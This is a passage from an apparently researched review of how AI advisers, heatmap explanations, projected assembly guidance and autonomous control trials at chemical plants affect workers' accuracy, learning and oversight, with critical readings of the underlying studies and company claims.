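Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards judged correctly and the share of defective boards judged correctly. With this measure, a worker cannot score well by approving every board.

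The AI's results imply that it misjudged five of the 200 pictures, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. It was therefore right 97.5% of the time, and workers checking its advice could improve on that only if c was more than 39 times f. Without the heatmap, c was about 13 times f. These workers caught most of the AI's errors but overruled so much good advice that they did worse than the AI would have done alone. With the heatmap, c was about 69 times f. The workers' plain accuracy works out at roughly 93.3% without the heatmap and 98.6% with it.

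The heatmap did not slow the workers down, as both groups took about five seconds per picture. It probably worked so well because it was easy to verify. A worker could compare the coloured spot with the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. An explanation of the reactor's low water flow would have the same advantage if it pointed to two readings, but not if it stated that the situation resembles earlier blockages.

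However, both values of c are based on the same five pictures, and other AI errors might be harder to spot. Defects were also more common than these workers normally see, and people may look less carefully when almost every board is good. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether a score without a heatmap is better or worse than no AI.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8% with the heatmap, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. The gain came from radiologists accepting correct advice more often. They overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without, so the heatmap may just have made them more likely to agree with the AI. The result may differ from the factory's because a shadow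 that the AI flags on an X-ray is harder to check by eye than a missing component.

The comparison between the radiologists and the AI also depends heavily on whether all errors are treated as equally serious. The AI alone was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, or 90%, and the radiologists with heatmaps were right on about 79%. Yet the radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, while the AI found 71.4%. The radiologists raised more false alarms, which is a sensible way to err when a missed lesion could be cancer. A plant should likewise decide how serious each kind of error is before it concludes that its inspectors are making the AI's results worse.

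### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

Circuit boards wait to be judged, whereas a chemical process continues while the operator decides. A research team from Turin, Dublin and elsewhere tested AI advice under these conditions, on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe the set-up. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. After an hour of training they spent an hour on three faults:

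- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a slow backup and turn down a pump in the meantime.
- Cooling failed further along the plant, with an alarm flood. Only a field operator could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

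The first of four groups had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had the AI.

The AI combined two methods. A probability model, built from the plant's physical equations, identified the fault and chose the next step. A second program, trained by trial and error, then proposed an exact setting. For the nitrogen flow, the probability model might allow 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program might propose 5.6. If the proposed value fell outside the model's range, the participant saw only the range. This precaution is sensible because people can inspect the equations behind the range but not the reasoning behind the exact value.

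*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 participants who had the AI with 23 who had everything except the AI. Those with the AI reacted faster, had fewer alarms and kept their settings closer to those in the procedures. In the first fault, they switched the nitrogen valve to manual after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds for the others. In the second, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. In the alarm flood, the difference in reaction time was not statistically significant.

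The participants with the AI understood the faults less well, though. When the experimenters asked during each fault what was happening, what participants planned to do and what result they expected, those with the AI scored lower than those without it. Yet both groups rated their own awareness about equally in a questionnaire. Participants may therefore not notice that they understand less, and a plant that relies on operators' opinions of an AI adviser could miss this problem.

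The team's analyses give different results for overall performance. When the faults were analysed separately, the AI group did better on the first two and no differently on the third. Abbas and colleagues averaged the three faults and found that the group without the AI did better overall, though the two groups were about equal at recovering the plant. Averages are a poor guide here, partly because response time doesn't mean the same thing for every fault. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, define it for the third fault as how long a participant kept the reactor under control, so a longer time is better, whereas a shorter time is better for the other two. If the averages used this definition, a longer average time could reflect either better or worse performance.

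The most serious limitation is that no participants received deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's proposed settings as optimal, so the experiment cannot show how many errors participants would have caught. The lower awareness scores are only indirect evidence that they would have caught fewer. Abbas and colleagues also describe an older experiment that found similar benefits, in which 32 graduate students chose procedures for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. A decision aid reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

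### Ignored advice and sorted alarms

Many participants in the formaldehyde experiment did not use the AI much. Amazu and colleagues observed that participants often preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to work through a procedure. Several did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedures together, thought the two contradicted each other, and stopped using the AI.

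Rejecting correct advice did less harm here than it would in an inspection task, because the procedures could also lead to the right action. But it still took extra time, and the confusion hurt performance. The interface was part of the problem. Early versions had no button for accepting a suggestion, and some participants went back to the procedures out of frustration. A plant that adds an AI adviser should therefore decide which source has priority and show the advice as a step in the existing procedure, rather than in a separate box that may seem to contradict it.

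The evidence that the AI reduced mental effort is mixed. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed 41 of the participants. Pupils, which widen with mental effort, were 5% to 9% smaller in the AI group (p = 0.003), but pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Pupils also respond to light, and the AI group spent more time looking at a different part of the screen, which may explain the difference. In the questionnaires, the AI group reported less frustration but no significant difference in overall workload. If the AI did reduce effort, it also reduced awareness, as happens when a control loop compensates for a fault without the operator noticing.

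Sorting the alarms was a simpler form of help. It made the most difference in the alarm flood, where the AI made the least. Amazu and colleagues found that participants with sorted alarms were less likely to let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm (p = 0.034) and kept it under control for longer (p = 0.002). They call the longer times a drawback, but by their own definition longer times are better. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen changed little.

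The comparison of sorted and unsorted alarms involved 31 statistical tests, of which one or two would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. Seven did, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain any one of them. A plant with badly organised alarms would still do well to sort them before buying an AI adviser. Sorting is cheaper and cannot produce a wrong diagnosis, although it can put an important alarm too low on the list.

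### Do people and AI do better together?

The workers at Siemens who had heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone, which is not the usual result. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together, on tasks from classifying images to writing code. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

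We would expect this pattern from the checking example. A person who is better than the AI at a task can often tell when its advice is wrong, but a person who is worse has trouble telling good advice from bad, and a strong AI makes few errors to catch. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and adding a human check will more often reduce accuracy unless the person has information that the AI lacks, such as knowing that a colleague has just diverted the reactor's cooling water.

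In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (first posted December 2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyze the 74 studies and argue that the average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer had been right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

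The reanalysis uses Hedges' g to measure the difference between the pair and whichever of the two did better alone. A positive value means the pair did better.

| Conditions | Results analysed | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
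| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The interval clearly excludes zero only for explanations without feedback, where the pair did worse than its stronger member. The reanalysis therefore does not establish that feedback makes the pair better than its stronger member, but it does suggest that feedback makes explanations more useful. Among the results with explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60, though the interval runs from 0 to 0.94. None of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

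The Siemens experiment seems to be an exception, since Senoner and colleagues do not mention any feedback on individual boards. But the picture of a faultless board served much the same purpose, because workers could use it to check each explanation on the spot. People may need some way to find out whether the AI is right, and feedback is one of several.

Feedback on AI advice is hard to provide in a plant. A technician who replaces a bearing on the AI's advice can see whether the old one was worn, but an operator who stops the feed on its advice will often never know whether the reactor would have overheated. Simulator training can provide some of this feedback, because the instructor can run the same fault again without the intervention. The Berlin experiments suggest that this training should include some wrong advice.

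What operators learn about an AI's errors can also go out of date. Krause and colleagues cite research showing that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the person and the AI perform worse together. One likely reason is that people keep checking the cases where the old version tended to fail, while the new version fails elsewhere. If a supplier updates the model every month, operators may never gain enough experience with the current version. Plants should therefore treat an update as a change to the operator's job and retest the operator and the AI together, not just the software.

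### What explanations add on average

A second meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), looks only at explanations. It combined 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between given options. People with explained AI advice did better than people with no AI. Their gain over people who had the same kind of advice without explanations was small, in a comparison based on 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

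This is consistent with the negative figure for explanations without feedback, because Haag compared people with and without explanations, while Berger and colleagues compared the human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. An explanation can raise a pair's score from 85% to 87% and still leave it below the 92% the AI would have reached alone.

The type of explanation did not make a significant difference either. Haag compared explanations that show which inputs mattered, those that show what would have to change for a different answer, and those that give similar cases. Whether the person can check the explanation against something else may matter more. The gain of 7.7 percentage points at Siemens is therefore a poor predictor of the gain from an AI that explains a drop in pressure by ranking 40 sensor readings by importance. An earlier experiment that Senoner and colleagues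 discuss found a gain of only 1.5 points, although its participants also saw deliberately biased explanations, which may have reduced their trust.

### Assistants that talk

Voice and language-model assistants are meant to answer technicians' questions while their hands are busy. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (Bousdekis, Foosherian et al., 2025) describes a voice assistant developed for quality control at the appliance maker Whirlpool. Unlike a language model, it converts speech to text, matches the question to a fixed list of requests, and reads out results from machine-learning models. A question outside the list gets no useful answer, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. A language model can respond to almost any question, but some of its answers will be wrong.

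Bousdekis and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment that assessed a language-model assistant for assembly work on its technical robustness, the workers' mental workload and their experience of using it. These measures are reasonable, but a worker can find an assistant pleasant and undemanding and still follow its wrong instructions. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants reacted faster but understood less, which is a reason not to judge such assistants by speed and satisfaction.

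Speech also makes advice harder to check. Bousdekis and colleagues note that existing methods for explaining machine-learning results rely largely on graphics and do not suit a voice interface. A technician who hears "replace the inlet valve" has nothing to compare it with. If the assistant also showed the two relevant readings or the manual page on a nearby screen, the technician would have something like the Siemens heatmap, but would have to glance away from the work to see it.

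A useful test of a language-model assistant would measure c and f directly, which takes many cases. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, 200 questions produce only about ten wrong answers. If staff catch five of the ten, the true value of c could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Estimating c to within ten percentage points either way would take about 100 wrong answers, and so about 2,000 questions. Testers can save time by planting errors, preferably ones the assistant has made before. If they plant too many, though, staff will check more carefully than they would at work.

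## Studies of step-by-step guidance in assembly work

Technicians can decide when to ask a voice assistant for help, but most worker guidance systems show every step of an assembly job in turn, whether or not the worker needs it. These systems are meant for plants that make many variants of a product or have to train new staff quickly. Most experiments have measured how fast and how accurately people work while the guidance is on. In a few, researchers also switched it off afterwards to find out whether the workers had learned the job or only followed the instructions.

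### How a guidance system works

The simplest systems show pictures on a tablet or screen, and the worker taps to move on. Pick-by-light systems light a lamp on the parts bin the worker should reach into next. Headsets lay the instructions over the worker's view, and projectors cast them onto the bench. *smARt.assembly*, a paper on one projection system, favors projectors because smart glasses have a narrow field of view and can be uncomfortable.

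Some systems also check the work. *Augmented Reality at the Workplace* (Funk, 2016), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, describes one with a projector and a depth camera above the bench. The projector lights the correct bin in green, and a red light appears if the worker reaches into the wrong one. When the camera detects a hand in the correct bin, the projector draws the outline of the part where it belongs. Once the worker has fitted the part and moved their hands away, the system compares the shape of the workpiece with a stored reference and shows the next step if they match. To create the instructions, an experienced worker assembles the product once under the camera, pausing for 1.5 seconds after each step.

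Of the six forms of help at the reactor, this guidance is the recommended action, repeated for every movement. Unlike in supervisory control, where a person monitors the machine, here sensors monitor the person.

### Comparisons with paper and video

*Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work* (Büttner, Prilla and Röcker, 2020) summarises an early experiment by Tang and others in which people built a 56-step model from Lego Duplo bricks. Headset instructions shown at the right spot on the model reduced errors but saved no time. Headsets did poorly in two later comparisons. Projection did better, but Büttner and colleagues do not credit it with a clear overall advantage over paper instructions.

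Projection seems most useful for finding parts. Funk had 16 people, mostly students, collect parts from a shelf with 30 compartments. They were faster with a cart that projected light onto the right compartment than with a paper list, spoken instructions or smart glasses. The glasses refreshed their picture only nine or ten times a second, so the experiment was not a fair test of headsets in general.

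Projected instructions bring little benefit on a short job. In another of Funk's experiments, 51 employees of a car manufacturer assembled an engine starter for the first time, in five steps. Two groups followed projected instructions and one followed a video. The projection groups averaged 1.1 and 1.2 errors, and the video group averaged 1.5. The differences in errors, time and workload were not statistically significant.

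*New workers or new tasks* reports an experiment in which 34 professional naval maintenance workers completed 3,128 small tasks, some with augmented reality and some with instructions on a desktop computer. Augmented reality was associated with shorter times, especially for inexperienced workers and when people switched between types of task. The switching result matters for plants with many product variants, where even skilled workers are partly beginners each time the product changes.

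### Eleven days of building engine starters

None of these experiments shows what happens when people work with guidance all day. Funk's thesis includes a study of all-day use at a German car plant, and *Working with Augmented Reality?*, a 2017 conference paper by Funk, Bächler and colleagues, presents a long-term analysis of this kind.

Three workers who had assembled engine starters for at least a year formed one team, and three who had never done so formed another. Each team worked six hours a day at three linked workplaces, where assembling a starter took 44 steps. The camera could not detect parts smaller than about a centimetre, so workers confirmed 13 of the steps with a foot pedal. Both teams had guidance for three days. The inexperienced team then worked without it for three days and the experienced team for two. The workers rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire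 on which higher scores mean more effort.

| | With guidance | Afterwards, without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced: time per starter | 109.4 s | 74.0 s |
| Experienced: assembly errors | 0 | 0 |
| Experienced: workload | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Inexperienced: time per starter | 113.6 s | 88.7 s |
| Inexperienced: assembly errors | 5 | 0 |
| Inexperienced: workload | 40.7 | 31.7 |

Both teams were significantly faster without guidance, but the differences in workload were not significant. The five errors are few, given that the inexperienced team built roughly 600 starters with guidance, as estimated from the number of recorded steps. The study shows that people can learn this job from projected instructions, because the inexperienced team later built starters from memory without error.

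Whether the guidance slowed anyone down is much less clear. Both teams worked with it first, so they had three days of practice by the time it ended, and even the experienced team was new to this layout. The study also timed each team as a whole, so the results describe only two teams and are weak evidence of how others would do.

The interviews give some reason to think the guidance did get in the way. Workers described it as an extra task, because they had to watch the colours and avoid setting off the red light. One complained that the pedal strained his left foot and that he "felt like a robot". They thought one day of guidance would have been enough. Most would not want to use the system every day, but they liked the idea of learning new tasks with it.

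### Does the help reverse with experience?

Help that aids beginners can hinder experts, which education researchers call the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that people can handle only a few new pieces of information at once. The outline on the bench saves a beginner from searching through a drawing. An experienced worker already knows where the part goes but still has to look at the outline and wait for the camera. Experts also don't work in the prescribed steps. In *Examining the Use of Model-Based Work Instructions*, a study of aviation technicians and students, the more experienced participants began to combine steps and skip some, which a system that checks every step would not allow.

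A full reversal means that guidance makes beginners faster and experts slower. In the car plant, both teams took longer with guidance, the inexperienced team by 25 seconds per starter and the experienced team by 35 seconds.

The figure for the inexperienced team is not evidence against the effect, because these workers were no longer beginners when the guidance ended. The study did not include a third team of beginners who started without guidance, which a proper test would need.

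The figure for the experienced team is more informative. If practice alone explained the gains, the inexperienced team should have gained more, since it had more to learn, but the experienced team did. The two teams were only four seconds apart with guidance and 15 seconds apart without it. The guidance seems to have slowed the experienced workers to a beginner's pace.

In an experiment by Mark, Rauch and Matt, people with projected instructions were faster at first, but the group with paper instructions overtook them after finding better ways to organise the work (described in Wotschack, Vladova and colleagues, 2023, *Learning via assistance systems in industrial manufacturing*). Among the naval workers, guidance helped experienced people less but did not put them at a disadvantage.

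The assembly data therefore fit a weaker version of the effect. Guidance helps people less as they learn a task, and it probably starts to hinder them when the system dictates the order and pace of the work. A display that workers can ignore should do less harm.

### What people remember the next day

Anyone who uses guidance for training needs to know how well workers remember the task without it. Büttner and colleagues had people learn to build a 24-part pneumatic model by heart from a trainer, projected instructions or a paper manual. Training stopped once they could build it without help. They tried again after 24 hours, and those who made mistakes trained until they had mastered it again. The last test came a week after the first session. The analysis covers 24 people, mostly from a university.

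| Average per person | Trainer (8 people) | Projection (9) | Paper (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the first day | 37.8 min | 41.6 min | 39.5 min |
| Errors after 24 hours | 0.9 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Further training on the second day | 2.1 min | 6.4 min | 10.3 min |
| Errors after a week | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

After 24 hours, the group taught by a trainer made significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups, and none of their errors affected the finished model. The projection and paper groups did not differ significantly. All three groups had seemed equally competent at the end of the first day, so a plant that signs off trainees after one faultless run could easily overestimate what they will remember.

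Over the two days, trainees with a trainer needed eight to ten minutes less than the others, but they took up about 40 minutes of the trainer's time. A plant that pays both trainers and trainees would therefore lose money by using a trainer, unless mistakes on the second day are expensive.

The groups did not differ significantly after a week, and Büttner and colleagues conclude that the training method makes no difference to long-term recall once people have learned a task properly. But a sizeable difference could go undetected in groups this small. The people who had forgotten most had also received the most extra training. Five of the eight people with a trainer had made no errors on the second day and so got no further training, and the trainer group's average error count tripled by the end of the week. It is safer to conclude that a test and a refresher on the second day can make up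 for a weaker method of training.

The paper manual also did worse than the table suggests, because the analysis leaves out two people who learned the task wrongly from it and were sure they had it right. It also leaves out one person in the projection group who could not learn the task within 90 minutes. Immediate error messages prevented such mislearning in the projection group, but an assistant watched the participants and triggered the messages by hand because the team did not think its hand-tracking was reliable enough. A plant would get this benefit only with sensors that make few mistakes.

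### A ten-minute introduction to the whole process

People can follow every step correctly without knowing what the steps are for. Wotschack and colleagues, from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and its partners, tested whether it helps to explain the whole process first. In a simulated factory in Potsdam, 59 students operated machines that made artificial knee joints. All learned from an assistance system that displayed each step. Before using it, 35 of them spent ten minutes with a person who explained how the process worked and how its tasks were connected. The other 24 had no introduction, and no group learned from a trainer alone. After the first few workpieces, everyone carried on without the system.

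In 90 minutes, the students with the introduction made 8.8 workpieces on average and the others made 8.3. The first group deviated slightly more from the prescribed sequence of steps, with an error score of 0.25 against 0.22. Wotschack and colleagues accept that these averages show no significant pattern, but conclude that knowledge of the process raises productivity. They rely largely on differences between groups of students. Among those who made at least ten workpieces, students with the introduction made more and had fewer errors. Among those who made six or fewer, students with the introduction averaged 4.0 workpieces, compared with 5.8 for those without it.

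This analysis is seriously flawed because it groups students by the result that the introduction was supposed to change. If the introduction slowed down some capable students, they would count as low achievers, and the introduction would appear to harm weaker students. A prior ability test, such as the concentration and dexterity tests that Büttner and colleagues used, would have avoided this problem. The error score is also a doubtful measure of understanding because it penalises any departure from the standard sequence, even a sensible one.

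The main argument for explaining the process is that workers will cope better when something unexpected happens. Weizenbaum Institute's *The ironies of automation* (2021) makes this argument using aircraft crashes in which faulty sensors misled the automation and then the pilots. But the experiment did not include an unforeseen fault, so it doesn't show how the two groups would have handled one. Researchers could easily add such a test, for example by putting a wrong part in one of the bins after the guidance ends.

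The experiment came closest to this when two sources of instructions conflicted. *Lernen mit Assistenzsystemen* (Vladova, Wotschack et al., 2020), an earlier report on the study, explains that the introduction included some advice missing from the assistance system, such as to return finished workpieces to the store. Participants correctly answered questions on some of this advice but did not follow it minutes later. Some had forgotten it, while others decided against it because the system showed something different, much like the Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis. A plant that adds training to a guidance system should first make sure that the two agree.

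The students' opinions of the system are hard to interpret. In the 2020 report, 27% of those who received the introduction and 21% of those who did not found the system annoying. The 2023 article gives 82% and 75% for almost the same people, so neither pair of figures is reliable. In both publications, most participants found the system helpful and many wanted a person they could ask.

### Guidance that fades as skill grows

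If guidance helps at first but later gets in the way, workers should get less of it as they improve. Funk's system in the car plant was meant to do this with three levels. Beginners saw an outline and a video, advanced workers saw only the outline, and experts saw nothing unless they made an error. The system set each worker's level by the share of steps with errors, moving them up to advanced below 15% and to expert below 5%.

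The experienced team completed only 7% of its steps at the expert level, and the inexperienced team only 2%. One reason was false alarms. When workers reached across the bench with the right arm to a bin on the left, the arm passed through the zones in front of other bins, and the system recorded a wrong pick. If that happens on one step in ten, even a worker who makes no mistakes has a recorded error rate of 10% and never leaves the advanced level. Better sensors would help, and so would a rule based on assembly errors rather than reaching movements.

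The other reason was that the projection went dark at the expert level, which made one worker think the system had crashed. A small light to show that the system was still checking might have prevented this confusion.

Büttner and colleagues let trainees choose among four levels of guidance, the last of which showed only errors. The trainees had to complete the model at this level before training ended, so their guidance had faded completely. They still averaged 4.4 errors the next day. The trainer also offered less help as people improved but got much better results, so fading alone cannot explain the trainer's success. The chance to ask questions may have mattered more.

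The best evidence for adapting instructions comes from an experiment by Westerfield and others, also described by Büttner and colleagues. People learned to assemble parts on a computer motherboard, and instructions tailored to each learner proved effective compared with a standard version. This supports instructions that respond to a learner's mistakes, which is not quite the same as instructions that fade. None of these studies compared fading guidance with constant guidance.

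An off switch may be a good start, since the workers in the car plant would have liked to turn the projection off once they felt confident. Confidence can be misplaced, as it was for the two people who mislearned the paper manual, so the error check should stay on when the instructions are off. The results from the naval workers suggest that the instructions should also come back on when the product changes.

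### Workers with cognitive impairments

Guidance that never fades may suit some people better, such as cognitively impaired workers. Funk, Mayer and Schmidt note in *Using In-Situ Projection to Support Cognitively Impaired Workers at the Workplace* that these workers usually get easy jobs with only a few steps. Funk's thesis examines a German sheltered workshop with 14 supervisors and 72 employees with cognitive or mental disabilities. The workshop divided its products into small tasks averaging about five steps, which workers did using pictures above the bins.

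Funk asked 15 workers with cognitive disabilities to build Duplo models of increasing size. They used projected outlines for one set and pictures on a screen beside the bench for another. Their supervisors estimated that individual workers normally produced from 5% to more than 40% as much as a worker without a disability.

| Bricks in the model | Time per brick, projection | Time per brick, pictures | Errors per brick, projection | Errors per brick, pictures |
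|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 s | 10.0 s | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 7.2 s | 9.5 s | 0 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 7.2 s | 11.6 s | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 8.0 s | 11.5 s | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 48 | 7.4 s | 14.2 s | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Workers were significantly faster with projection than with pictures at every model size, and they made significantly fewer errors from 12 bricks upwards. On the largest model, which took 96 steps (counting each pick and each placement), they made about 12 errors with pictures and about one with projection. This is probably because a picture gets harder to read as the model grows, while a projected outline stays as easy to follow. In the days afterwards, participants asked their supervisors when they could work at the "workplace with the lights" again.

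These are the strongest results for guidance in any of the assembly studies, but the task was easy to guide. It involved no tools, and all the participants had played with Duplo. Another experiment had 64 impaired workers assemble a real product, a clamp. Compared with no visual guidance, projected outlines reduced the mental effort that workers reported and made them feel that they performed better, but the improvements in time and errors were not statistically significant.

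The Duplo results also do not show how long the benefit lasts, because each session took about an hour. Some of these workers might eventually learn a 48-part product and find the projection a nuisance, as the car workers did. Those who cannot memorise it could use permanent guidance to assemble whole products instead of five-step fragments, but they would depend on the system completely. Some participants left their hands over the brick they had just placed, which blocked the camera, and a researcher had to move the instructions on for them. In a workshop, a supervisor would have to be nearby to do this.

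## Company trials and worker surveys

A few chemical plants now let AI set valves on running equipment or advise the operators who do. These trials involve real hazards and experienced staff, and the longest has lasted more than four years. However, most information about them comes from the companies that sell or use the systems. Surveys of workers are independent of those companies, but few respondents work in a control room.

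### A distillation column under AI control

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi in Japan. A distillation column separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Operators have to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Neither ordinary control loops nor more advanced control software managed this, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, the company that supplied the AI.

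Yokogawa and ENEOS used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. The program was trained on a simulator built from plant data, because mistakes on the real column would have been costly. If engineers found its behaviour hard to explain, they trained it further. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. After that, the program controlled the valves directly.

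From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover, and all the product met its specification. At the old rate, operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yokogawa (2023) then reported almost a year of stable operation, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and ENEOS formally adopted the system. According to the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, by 2026 it had run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. Four years without such a problem is a good record, but at the 95% confidence level it is still compatible with a true rate of three such problems every four years.

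The companies say the AI uses 40% less steam than manual control did. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not cover the whole plant. The announcement does not describe how the companies matched the periods they compared. Weather alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference over a year, but maintenance or a change in the feed could explain part of it.

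Yokogawa's claim that the AI coped with changes to the plant is less certain. In 2023 the company said the same model had stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *“A world's first” is now routine*, an undated case study, describes a new version that started up in April 2022, after the shutdown. Most of the four-year record therefore seems to come from a revised model, not the one that passed the 35-day test.

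### What the operators still do

The AI can move the valves only within fixed limits, and the plant's ordinary alarms, interlocks and safety systems remain active. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control. This is sensible because a mistake by the AI does not disable the other protections.

Operators were hesitant to use their power to stop the AI, though. In the case study, a plant employee recalls several phone calls during the 35-day test from operators asking whether they could stop it. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The test ended without a manual takeover, evidently in part because people decided to leave the AI running. A plant that counts on its operators to stop an AI should tell them beforehand when they can do so without asking.

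The staff have since become very confident in the model, and one of them rates it 100% reliable. That confidence is understandable after four good years, but the Berlin students who had never seen their aid fail checked it less than those who had.

Going back to conventional control is also harder than it sounds, because it means adjusting these two valves by hand every 15 minutes, a task that once relied on the judgement of experienced staff. Operators who have rarely done this since 2022 may have lost the skill, as Bainbridge predicted, and new colleagues may never have had it. Watching the AI may teach people new techniques, as one employee suggests, but it does not give them practice, and none of the published accounts mentions regular manual control. A few hours of it each month would use some extra steam but would show whether the operators can still do the job.

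Yokogawa also claims that the AI reduced workload and mental stress. The lower workload is plausible because the AI has taken over so many adjustments, but the company gives no measurements of stress.

### Advice on saving steam

Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS system calculates an efficient way to run a plant but leaves the decision to the operator. *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (November 2026), an article in Evonik's own magazine, describes the system's use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One application is producing 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules.

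Engineers have long had simulations of such processes, but these can take hours to run, which is too slow for decisions during a shift. The COMPAS team simulated more than a million operating states and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. A dashboard shows the operator a recommendation based on current plant data. Because the training data come from simulations, they include conditions that have rarely or never occurred at the plant. This should make the advice more dependable in unusual conditions, provided the simulation is accurate under those conditions.

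In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. Evonik does not explain why emissions fell more than steam use. The team projects potential savings of 9% to 18% in the long term.

Evonik does not report how often operators reject the advice. If they accept nearly all of it, the result is much the same as letting the software act directly, except that operators carry out the decisions. Their reasons for rejecting it, if they often do, would show what knowledge the model lacks.

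Part of the saving probably comes from smaller margins. Operators often run such plants with more separation than the product needs, so that a small disturbance does not spoil it. Running closer to the limit uses less energy but gives operators less time to react. An evaluation of the system should therefore count spoiled product as well as steam.

### The AI control room at Ruwais

In June 2025, the plastics producer Borouge (2025) announced that it would test AI-powered operations at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi with the US automation company Honeywell. The project was to deliver the petrochemical industry's first "AI-driven control room". In August, Borouge announced a second trial at Ruwais, with Yokogawa, and also described that one as the first.

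Borouge declared the Honeywell trial a success in January 2026. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), results from live production "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These figures are projections, and the announcement gives no measured gains, baseline or definition of efficiency.

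The figure for downtime would be especially hard to confirm in a short trial. If a plant averages five unplanned stops a year, a 20% reduction would mean one fewer. But if stops occur at random, the plant would have four or fewer in 44% of years without any improvement. It would take data from many years, or from many similar plants, to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the product used in the trial, and planned to sell it from the third quarter. Borouge International, the group that now runs the site, still described its next step as further demonstration and an assessment of whether to expand. TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the group set a target of $100 million in value from AI and digitalisation by 2027. That target covers all the group's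 operations and does not measure how well the control room works.

Honeywell says the system makes both recommendations and automated decisions, but the announcements do not specify which decisions it took by itself at Ruwais. Honeywell's Colin Hams described the product in more detail in a talk covered in Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). It has three software agents:

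- The sensor agent looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but still give plausible readings, and so set off no alarm.
- The anomaly agent uses machine learning on past data to find unusual patterns across connected parts of the plant.
- The condition agent applies fixed rules.

A small language model turns the plant's written procedures into instructions for these agents. Where no procedure exists, it interviews engineers. The plant's experts check each response before operators can use it, so the model cannot invent one during an emergency. This check gives less protection against situations that none of the experts foresaw, which was Müller's concern about ready-made solutions.

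The product can also act on its own, for example by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. This usually helps, because a false reading can mislead both the operator and the control loops. But if the reactor's temperature really is rising while the other readings still look normal, the product may treat the rise as sensor drift. Substituting a calculated 80 °C would then hide the only reading that showed the rise. The screen should therefore mark any calculated value clearly and keep the original reading beside it.

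### How useful is ten minutes' warning?

Honeywell reports that in "multiple pilots", not just at Ruwais, its system made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. At the reactor, that might be enough time to switch to chilled water before the temperature alarm, but not to find and clean the strainer.

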